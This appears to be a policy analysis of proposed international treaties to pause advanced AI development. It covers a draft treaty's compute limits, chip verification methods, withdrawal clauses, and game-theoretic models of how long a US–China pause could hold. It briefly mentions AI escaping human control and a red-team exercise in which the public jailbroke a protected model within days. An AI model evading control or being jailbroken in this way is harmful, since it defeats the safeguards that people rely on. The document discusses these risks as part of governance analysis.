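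## A draft treaty to halt advanced AI and how it would end

Smaller allies would run great risks if they tried to limit AI against American wishes, so some researchers have drafted a treaty to limit it that the United States and China would enforce together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, set out fifteen articles with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

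The agreement would stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The drafters want this pause to last until developers can build such systems safely, which could take decades, and the draft sets no date for restarting.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had already proposed a moratorium modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues offer much more detail but describe their numbers as guesses. An earlier version of their draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, acknowledges that its drafters were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

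### Two governments with a veto

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would act by consensus and oversee a technical body that coordinates inspections. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join, because members could buy AI chips that outsiders could not, and because the two powers could pressure countries that refused.

Allied governments would have little say over amendments to the treaty. An amendment takes effect once the council's members agree, so the United States and China could change Britain's or Japan's obligations without their consent. By contrast, the F-35 test memorandum required even Australia, which paid about 3 percent, to approve any change to the cost ceiling.

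The drafters defend the small council by arguing that fewer parties can revise the rules faster. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general, acting alone, could change the limits for thirty days. The council could also admit countries with particular leverage over AI, which would give the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea a good case for seats. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

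### How much training would remain legal

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Developers would need approval to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft prohibits anything larger. It sets a tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is any training after a model's initial training, and applies this limit to all existing models.

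These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the maximum, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a figure below the frontier because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also expect better methods to produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

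A developer seeking approval would have to show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the calculations. Both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing. To protect secrets, the technical body could review the data on site, and inspectors could not take any of it away.

The most obvious drawback is that nobody would build better models. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities, hurt the industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. But they argue that people could keep using existing models and that developers could still build narrow systems for medicine or driving, some of them above the ceiling. Their main argument is that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the losses. A government that put the chance at one in ten thousand might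 well disagree.

### Bringing the chips under guard

Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce a limit on training. The draft counts chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. The owner could still use the chips remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

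The number 16 follows from the training limits. Running at half their maximum speed with low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. At that rate, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table gives the same calculation for larger clusters, along with the drafters' deadline for authorities to register them.

| Chips in cluster (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
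|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips from their size and power use, but are unsure about those with 1,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the treaty's compute ceiling in 12 days. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China, enough for at least a hundred such clusters.

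The draft's deadlines also conflict. Article V gives governments 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters. The two-year deadline is more believable, because a cluster of 16 chips is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

### Better algorithms under a fixed ceiling

A compute ceiling does not stop algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the calculations needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips could train it in a week. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, so monitoring would cost more as the pause went on. A single invention can also bring a sudden gain. The transformer, the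 design behind today's language models, reduced the calculations needed by a factor of about seven.

The draft therefore also restricts research. Governments would have to supervise or ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreads training across many small sites, or produces better AI chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, but they acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need just a few people with ordinary computers.

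Restricting research could also slow safety work, some of which requires experiments on capable models. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop progress. They also doubt that a short pause would be enough if it relied on AI systems to do the safety research. Early systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

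Governments could abuse the power to track researchers and supervise data centres. The drafters reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. They suggest narrow mandates, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. Their comparison is convincing if someone is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. If that is decades away, governments would hold the new powers for a long time before those powers prevented anything.

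### Governments' own projects

The draft applies the same training limits to governments as to companies. An American military laboratory that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would need a Chinese inspector's written approval, and a Chinese laboratory would need an American's. Allies working together would get no exemption. The AUKUS partners' algorithms for analysing sonar data may fall below the threshold, but a large language model for their three armed forces would exceed it.

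The treaty would also require monitoring of military data centres with more than 16 chips. To make this more acceptable, Article VII allows more automatic checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that other members may consider special treatment unfair. They leave the details to negotiation, although a secret military project is probably what each side would fear most from the other.

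A member that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspicious site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a search of their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring both to keep monitoring each other with their own intelligence agencies. The Chemical Weapons Convention also authorises challenge inspections, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that none has ever taken place.

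### Pressure on countries that stay out

Members would refuse to sell countries outside the agreement AI chips or the machines that make them. If an outside country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII would allow them to sabotage that country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its AI facilities. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not take territory or overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

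The draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. If France stayed out and a French company trained a model as large as DeepSeek's V3, France could in principle be attacked, even by its own allies. The Executive Council would review each attack, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

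Scher and colleagues argue that states already behave this way, citing the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They also argue that explicit rules deter better than unspoken threats. They base Article XII on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though the Charter mentions that right only in response to an armed attack. Iran was much weaker than the countries that bombed it, but striking American or Chinese data centres would risk nuclear war, so Article XII would mainly deter smaller states.

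### A route in stages

The drafters expect governments to accept all this only in stages. First, the United States and China would promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. Next, they would negotiate limits and test verification methods on each other, and only then bring the full agreement into force. During the halt, governments would work on safety and prepare for effects such as unemployment, and eventually they would allow superintelligence under safeguards.

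Partners in a weapons programme also commit themselves one phase at a time, and a government that never went beyond exchanging reports would still have learned something about its rival. The drawback is delay, and Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread and algorithms will improve while governments build trust. They wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was concerned enough to agree to a halt, and Trump's opposition to regulation suggests that this is still true of the American government.

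### What inspectors could learn, and what they would see

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask which checks would work against a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. The table summarises the main checks. The readiness estimates assume that governments start serious work now.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What it reveals |
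|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has and whether they stay there | Within a year | The site and its equipment, but no code |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | 2 to 4 years | Approximate location |
| Repeating logged work | Whether chips did what their owner reported | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Code and models, unless that centre is secure |
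| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups are not training one large model together | Existing technology with minor changes | Cabling, but no code |
| Secure processors sealed in with chips | What the chips are doing | 1 to 2 years, plus time to fit them | Only what both sides agree to report, if the seal holds |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden chips, training or research | Now | Whatever a person knows |

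Inspectors could check a log of each chip's work by repeating a sample of the reported jobs in a trusted data centre. They would then calculate whether the unexplained hours left enough time for a forbidden training run. For example, a site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 96 percent of the month's work to rule out a violation.

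Repeating a job also requires its code and the model, which a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. One possible solution from cryptography is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. But Baker and colleagues point out that existing versions for AI do not hide a model's architecture, which companies often regard as highly sensitive.

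Limiting the connections between chips avoids this problem. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange a lot of data, whereas chips that run a model for users mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate quickly within a group of, say, 128 but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods available soon. However, it would hamper services that produce images or video, and new training methods might need less communication. It also doesn't suit the later draft treaty well, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. Inspectors would need smaller groups or further checks.

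Inspectors could also measure how much electricity a chip uses. A state might disguise training by running it 20 percent slower, so inspectors would first have to see the code and record its normal power use. After that, they could monitor the power use alone.

The most flexible method is to seal a small secure processor in a box with the AI chip. The processor could record the chip's work or block forbidden training, and the box would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Each side would need to be sure the other had not built in a secret way around the controls. When Scher and colleagues revisited these controls in 2025, they knew of no significant progress since the previous year. Until the controls exist, their draft relies on inspectors at the data centres and requires owners to switch off any chips that nobody can verify.

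All these methods are better at detecting new training than at checking what existing models do. In August 2025 the drafters thought current models could do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By November 2026 Burnham was warning that AI was close to improving itself. If he is right, inspectors would also have to check that nobody uses existing models for forbidden research, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder.

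### When would the halt end?

The draft agreement has no end date. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a consensus on how to make superintelligence safe and a record of solving safety problems over several years. The fifteen articles include none of these conditions. The restrictions would stay in place until the Executive Council agreed to change them, so either the United States or China could keep them indefinitely.

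A member could withdraw on its own after 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its covered chips and advanced chip-making equipment. The United States would have paid about as much to leave MEADS as to stay, but a country leaving this agreement would lose its AI industry. The drafters found no earlier treaty with such demanding terms, and it is hard to see who could make the United States or China comply. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

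Finke focuses on how the agreement would end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a limit on training compute, that some countries outside the agreement have a modest ability to develop frontier AI, and that no member can switch off another's chips. He calls any condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition, and any condition for permanently ending the agreement a termination condition. Governments could raise the limit in several steps before ending the agreement.

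He judges possible conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, which requires that the condition hold only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try hard to satisfy it early. The second is sovereignty, because a government that has no acceptable way out is more likely to break the rules. The third is verifiability, which means that all members can tell whether someone has met the condition. The fourth is precedent, because governments are likely to trust terms that have worked before.

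These criteria often conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is not tied to risk, and companies could prepare to train huge models the day after the treaty expires. Progress in safety is a more accurate condition but harder to verify. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had relied on the first test would have raised the limit too early.

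### How earlier treaties let states leave

Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties for precedents and found none that specifies criteria for ending the treaty entirely once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover a state that wants to leave before then.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to withdraw | Use of the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least about 14 years | 2 years, ending it for all | Japan gave notice |
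| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
| Ozone convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No fixed end | 1 year, after the first 4 years | None |
| START nuclear arms treaty, 1991 | 15 years, extendable by 5 | 6 months | None |
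| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | No fixed end | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Nuclear weapons ban treaty, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | None |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

The naval treaty came closest to an automatic ending, since one member's notice released everyone. A right to leave can also cause disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect and left in 2003, but many members still do not recognise its departure. Omitting the exit clause from a treaty would not settle whether members could leave, because the Vienna Convention's default rules would then apply.

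A long wait to withdraw from a treaty can outlast the government that wants to leave. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but could not complete the withdrawal until November 2020, and the country rejoined under his successor within four months. Long notice periods may also encourage states to join. According to theories summarised in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), an exit clause reassures a state that it can leave if circumstances change, while the notice period protects it from partners leaving suddenly.

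### Why four months?

For AI, Finke recommends a shorter wait. He imagines a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, that gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members want to be free of the limit before that country can overtake them. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but Finke uses the roughly four months in which one developer completed a frontier facility.

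A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free to train larger models just as the outsider's data centre opened. With the 12 months in the MIRI draft, it would have to wait another eight months. Four months is short compared with other treaties. Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed 86 international agreements in *Exit, No Exit*, and Finke places his four-month figure at the 28th percentile of their notice periods, so roughly seven in ten required at least that much notice.

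Finke's calculation depends on a limit so high that reaching it takes a large modern data centre. But 10,000 chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit in little more than a day, and an outsider could probably install that many in less than four months or might already have them. The calculation also depends on members noticing the construction as soon as it begins. Finke acknowledges that faster building would shorten the right notice period and that reliable monitoring of outsiders would change the calculation.

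### Five years, then a decision

Finke's final recommendation is a five-year agreement. During that time, the members set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the halt, which must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members cannot agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member may leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke would omit this right if no one outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

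Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. The two proposals also differ in what happens when governments disagree. Under the MIRI draft, the halt continues unless the United States and China agree to relax it, so either country can keep it in place. Finke's plan ends the halt after five years unless the members agree to continue, so a government that wants to resume development can refuse to extend it.

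Neither arrangement gives a cautious ally such as Norway much protection. Norway could not extend Finke's agreement if China or the United States refused, and under the MIRI draft it would have no vote. Finke suggests that if unanimity seems too unlikely, a chosen group of members could decide for everyone. That would prevent a single small state from blocking the next phase, but Norway would have to either accept the group's decision to restart or use its right to leave, which would not stop the others.

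## How long a country could pause AI alone, and how long a joint pause could last

Finke based the four-month notice period on how quickly an outsider might catch up with the members of an agreement. A government that wanted to pause alone would need a similar estimate, since its pause could last only until a rival caught up. The United States leads in frontier AI and China is second, so nearly all the evidence is about how long China would need.

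### How far ahead is the United States?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability. American companies have developed every model at the top of that index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months, though the gap has ranged from four months to 14. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months and linked it to American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

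On other measures the American lead has almost gone. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described the gap as "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

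Two months later, Qi Ruifeng noted in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came 12th with 47 points, 28 percent below the 65 points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model had ranked fourth until late October, when the firm added harder software engineering and science tasks and more private questions to its tests.

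Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to test. A percentage gap also shrinks when a test is easy enough for every good model to pass, and it doesn't show how long a government could pause. The estimate of seven to nine months is more useful for that.

### What happens when the leader stops

If the United States stopped, China would probably need longer to catch up than the length of the current American lead. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the American forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to reach the level at which the United States had stopped. They expect catching up to take longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies stopped, they would produce nothing new for China to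 copy.

The economist Gan (2026) modeled this idea mathematically in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering of AI systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1.

Let *G* be the capability gap between the two countries, and *G*₀ the gap on the day the leader stops. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* each month. Diffusion, which covers everything the follower learns from the leader, closes a fixed fraction *δ* of whatever gap remains, because there is less to copy as the follower gets closer. After the leader stops, the gap changes at the rate

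d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*)

and after *t* months it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*) *e*^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*

The follower catches up when *G* reaches zero. If *u* = *δG*₀/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research on the day of the halt, this happens after

T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

A follower that had kept pace until then was moving at a speed of *a* + *δG*₀, so its lag in months was *L* = *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀). Dividing one time by the other gives

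T*/*L* = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

If the follower copies nothing, *u* is zero and the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. The more the follower depends on copying, the longer a leader that pauses stays ahead.

Gan assumed a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both within the forecasters' ranges. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is then 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion must therefore have supplied 3.9/4.9, or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress before the halt. Each month, diffusion closes ln(4.9)/12, or about 13 percent, of the remaining gap. After six months the follower has closed about 69 percent of the original gap. It needs six more months to close the last 31 percent because it has little left to copy and must do most of the research itself.

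Gan worked backwards to the 80 percent share from the forecasters' judgement of 12 months. Nobody has measured the share. In Gan's fuller simulation, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, the share is 81 percent and diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

The United States could lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up by making its models harder to copy. When Gan halves the rate of diffusion, the longest pause the leader can take alone grows from 12 months to about 15. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, adds only about 1.4 months, because the follower keeps the capacity it already has.

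### When slowing down loses the lead

A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. Suppose it advances at a steady speed *ν*. The gap then moves towards a level where the leader's progress balances the follower's:

*G** = (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*

If *ν* is at least as large as *a*, this level is zero or higher and the follower never overtakes the leader. If *ν* is smaller than *a*, the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader reaches the end of the scale first. To keep its lead, a country therefore only has to match the follower's own research, because diffusion stops when the two are equal.

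In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same date and level of capability. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the leader can match the follower's speed by using 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the leader uses only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

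Slowing down can gain more time than stopping. A leader that devotes about 0.85 percent of its compute to capability research finishes in 47 months instead of 18, just as the follower catches up. By then, though, the leader has no time left to respond to anything the follower does, and an unrestrained rival has been building dangerous systems for most of those 47 months.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow AI late in its development, when the dangers are greatest and the systems can help most with safety research. Its proposals include a limit on each company's monthly risk and a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In Gan's simulation, such rules reduce the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the world's total risk, from 80 percent in an open race to 97 percent with the risk limit and 87 percent with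 the age rule. Total risk rises in the simulation because the leader slows down just as its AI becomes most capable, and the follower catches up at that level.

Fixed shares of compute work better in the simulation. If the leader devotes 5 percent of its compute to capability research, 25 percent to safety and the rest to serving customers, the total risk falls to 41 percent. The AI Futures Project suggests the same split as an earlier step and accepts that staying longer at lower levels may be wiser while models are easy to steal or distil. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether China would keep racing.

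### What a pause might do to the risk

If both countries race at full speed, Gan estimates an 80 percent chance of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI, before one country reaches the end of the scale. The estimate falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety work, and to 27 percent if both pause for 12 months.

A 12-month joint pause is hardly safer than a unilateral one, because in both cases the leader finishes first after a year of extra safety work. But a joint pause can last longer. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake it, whereas a 24-month joint pause reduces the risk to 7 percent.

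All these percentages depend on inputs that Gan chose or borrowed. The starting point, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for a country developing AI at full speed, comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan set the benefit of safety research so that a year's pause, with compute held fixed, would cut that risk to 40 percent, the project's guess for a well-run system of safety rules. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 26 percent.

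The most important assumption is that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If the follower instead continues to the end of the scale, with safety research half as productive as the leader's, the risk is 79 percent rather than 7 with a 24-month joint pause, and 94 percent rather than 29 with the 12-month unilateral pause. A country with the best AI might be able to stop its rival from causing a catastrophe, but a government should not count on that when it decides how long to pause.

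### The temptation to cheat

During a joint pause, each government would worry that the other was secretly continuing. Gan treats this as a game in which each country chooses whether to pause or advance. The table gives one country's payoff for each combination of choices, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

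Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of full control of the strategic benefits of AI at 4. If both countries make the same choice, they share control equally, which is worth 2 to each. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A country in a joint pause therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that cheats successfully gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

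A country gains by advancing whatever its rival does, so without monitoring both advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, even though both would prefer the joint pause. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gan admits that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control.

Monitoring can change the choice if it uncovers cheating soon enough. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal a secret programme, and *w* the response window, the time in which a country can still answer a rival's secret advance before losing its position. The chance of discovering a cheat in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). The other country then resumes development, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, and the cheat also ends up with 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

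3.2*e*^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to *e*^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2, and therefore to

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. That is the response window, so *m* must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, the chance of discovering a secret programme in time is 32 percent.

Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, but Gan assumes that a monitoring level of *m* reduces that gain by 27*m*. Neither country will therefore accept a level above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating is below that maximum.

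A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating here because a country that cheats risks losing most of the benefit of cooperation. If it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, cheating from the first day would still succeed about 51 percent of the time. A cautious government would probably want much better odds of detection before it stopped its own companies.

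### Why a joint pause weakens with time

Both countries' AI stays at the same level during the pause, but Gan assumes that their stocks of chips keep growing and that compute doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating later can therefore catch up faster, which leaves less time to respond and requires more monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (*m*) | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
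|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The countries refuse to pay once the payoff falls below 1.0, the value of an open race. This happens after month 18.9, when the window is shorter than 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). The agreement then fails even if no country cheats, and the leader has the same lead as on the first day.

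The date is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which a joint pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matching safety research makes the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable. In the simulation, it cuts the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries are then less tempted to cheat and are willing to pay for more monitoring, so they can manage with a response window of 5.44 months.

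If monitoring costs half as much, they can manage with 3.45 months. The example then ends at month 31.8, this time because a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, which Gan assumes comes after 36 months.

The result also depends on how harmful it is to be overtaken. Gan treats being overtaken as the loss of the leader's position. Yet in the simulation, a leader that waits out all 36 months while the follower cheats from the start still reaches the end of the scale first, because the leader's research is so much faster. Being overtaken is therefore dangerous only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

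Gan's game also assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, whereas the simulation gives 80 percent. With the simulated risks, racing is so dangerous at first that a country would rather be overtaken than resume, so its threat to resume deters nobody. After about six months, safety research lowers the danger enough to make the threat believable, and the joint pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

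### If the two countries are nearly equal

The follower Gan describes has much less research capacity of its own than the leader. A stronger follower would shorten the response window even if it stayed six months behind.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which a joint pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 81 percent | 12.0 | 18.9 |
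| 61 percent | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41 percent | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 | It cannot start |
| None, and the follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | It cannot start |

Cheaper monitoring matters most in the last two cases. At half the assumed cost, even rivals with equal compute could begin a joint pause.

If the Stanford researchers are right that the two countries are already level, either could take the lead as soon as it cheated. According to Gan, no joint pause can start if a lead of six months of full-speed progress would be decisive. If a decisive lead would take 12 months of such progress, the pause can hold until month 12.4.

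### Could Plan A last five years?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario for a much longer halt, called Plan A, which it offers as a recommendation and not as a prediction. In the project's *AI 2040*, companies would create superintelligence in 2030 without the plan. With it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

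Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, describes the plan as an arms control deal. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked on them, and other countries with major AI projects or important parts of the chip supply chain would eventually join. Co-author Thomas Larsen said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to slow AI development so that progress that might otherwise take a single year takes perhaps a decade.

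A five-year pause is nearly twice as long as the most favourable case in Gan's example. The comparison is rough, because Gan's countries stop at a lower level of AI and plan to restart after 36 months. But Plan A may well be harder to sustain. It would make all AI research public, which would help each side check on the other but would also erase much of the American lead, so the two countries would enter the pause as near equals.

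Under Gan's formula for equal countries, a long joint pause would be difficult to sustain. If 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive and research capacity doubled every year, a cheating country in the fifth year would have 32 times its initial research capacity. The response window would shrink from 12 months to about 16 days. With the payoffs in the example, monitoring would have to cost about a thirteenth of what Gan assumes for the pause to remain worthwhile.

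Plan A argues that monitoring would be cheap. About 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. The first equipment for checking them would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. In Gan's example, by contrast, monitoring takes 57 percent of each country's gain from cooperation on the first day. Gan's units can't be converted to dollars, so the two estimates are hard to compare, but monitoring may well cost less money than the example suggests. Gan leaves out the risk that inspectors could learn secrets a government wants to keep.

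The paper also argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is a good argument while the open projects are advancing, but the pause would stop them. Under Gan's assumptions, a covert project with 1 percent of a country's compute would work at about a tenth of full speed. If its stock of chips did not grow, it would make about six months' worth of full-speed progress in five years. That might be tolerable, but the project would become more dangerous if it could keep adding chips.

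The growth of compute is therefore the main thing Plan A has to control. The AI Futures Project calls unused chips "dry tinder" because they could cause very rapid progress if an agreement collapsed. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would put each side's chips at risk if the agreement broke down. Governments could also stop adding chips during the pause. In Gan's equations, the response window would then stay the same length, so a pause that could hold at the start could hold throughout. But the countries would have to give up growth in their AI services as well as better models.

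### Would pausing alone cost less, or more?

The AI Futures Project favours a joint pause but thinks the United States could safely begin alone. China might follow because it also wants AI to be safe. If China did not follow and was about to take the lead, American companies could speed up again. The group also points out that these companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence agencies. If China would steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it, racing would gain the United States very little, and spending a year on security might leave the country further ahead.

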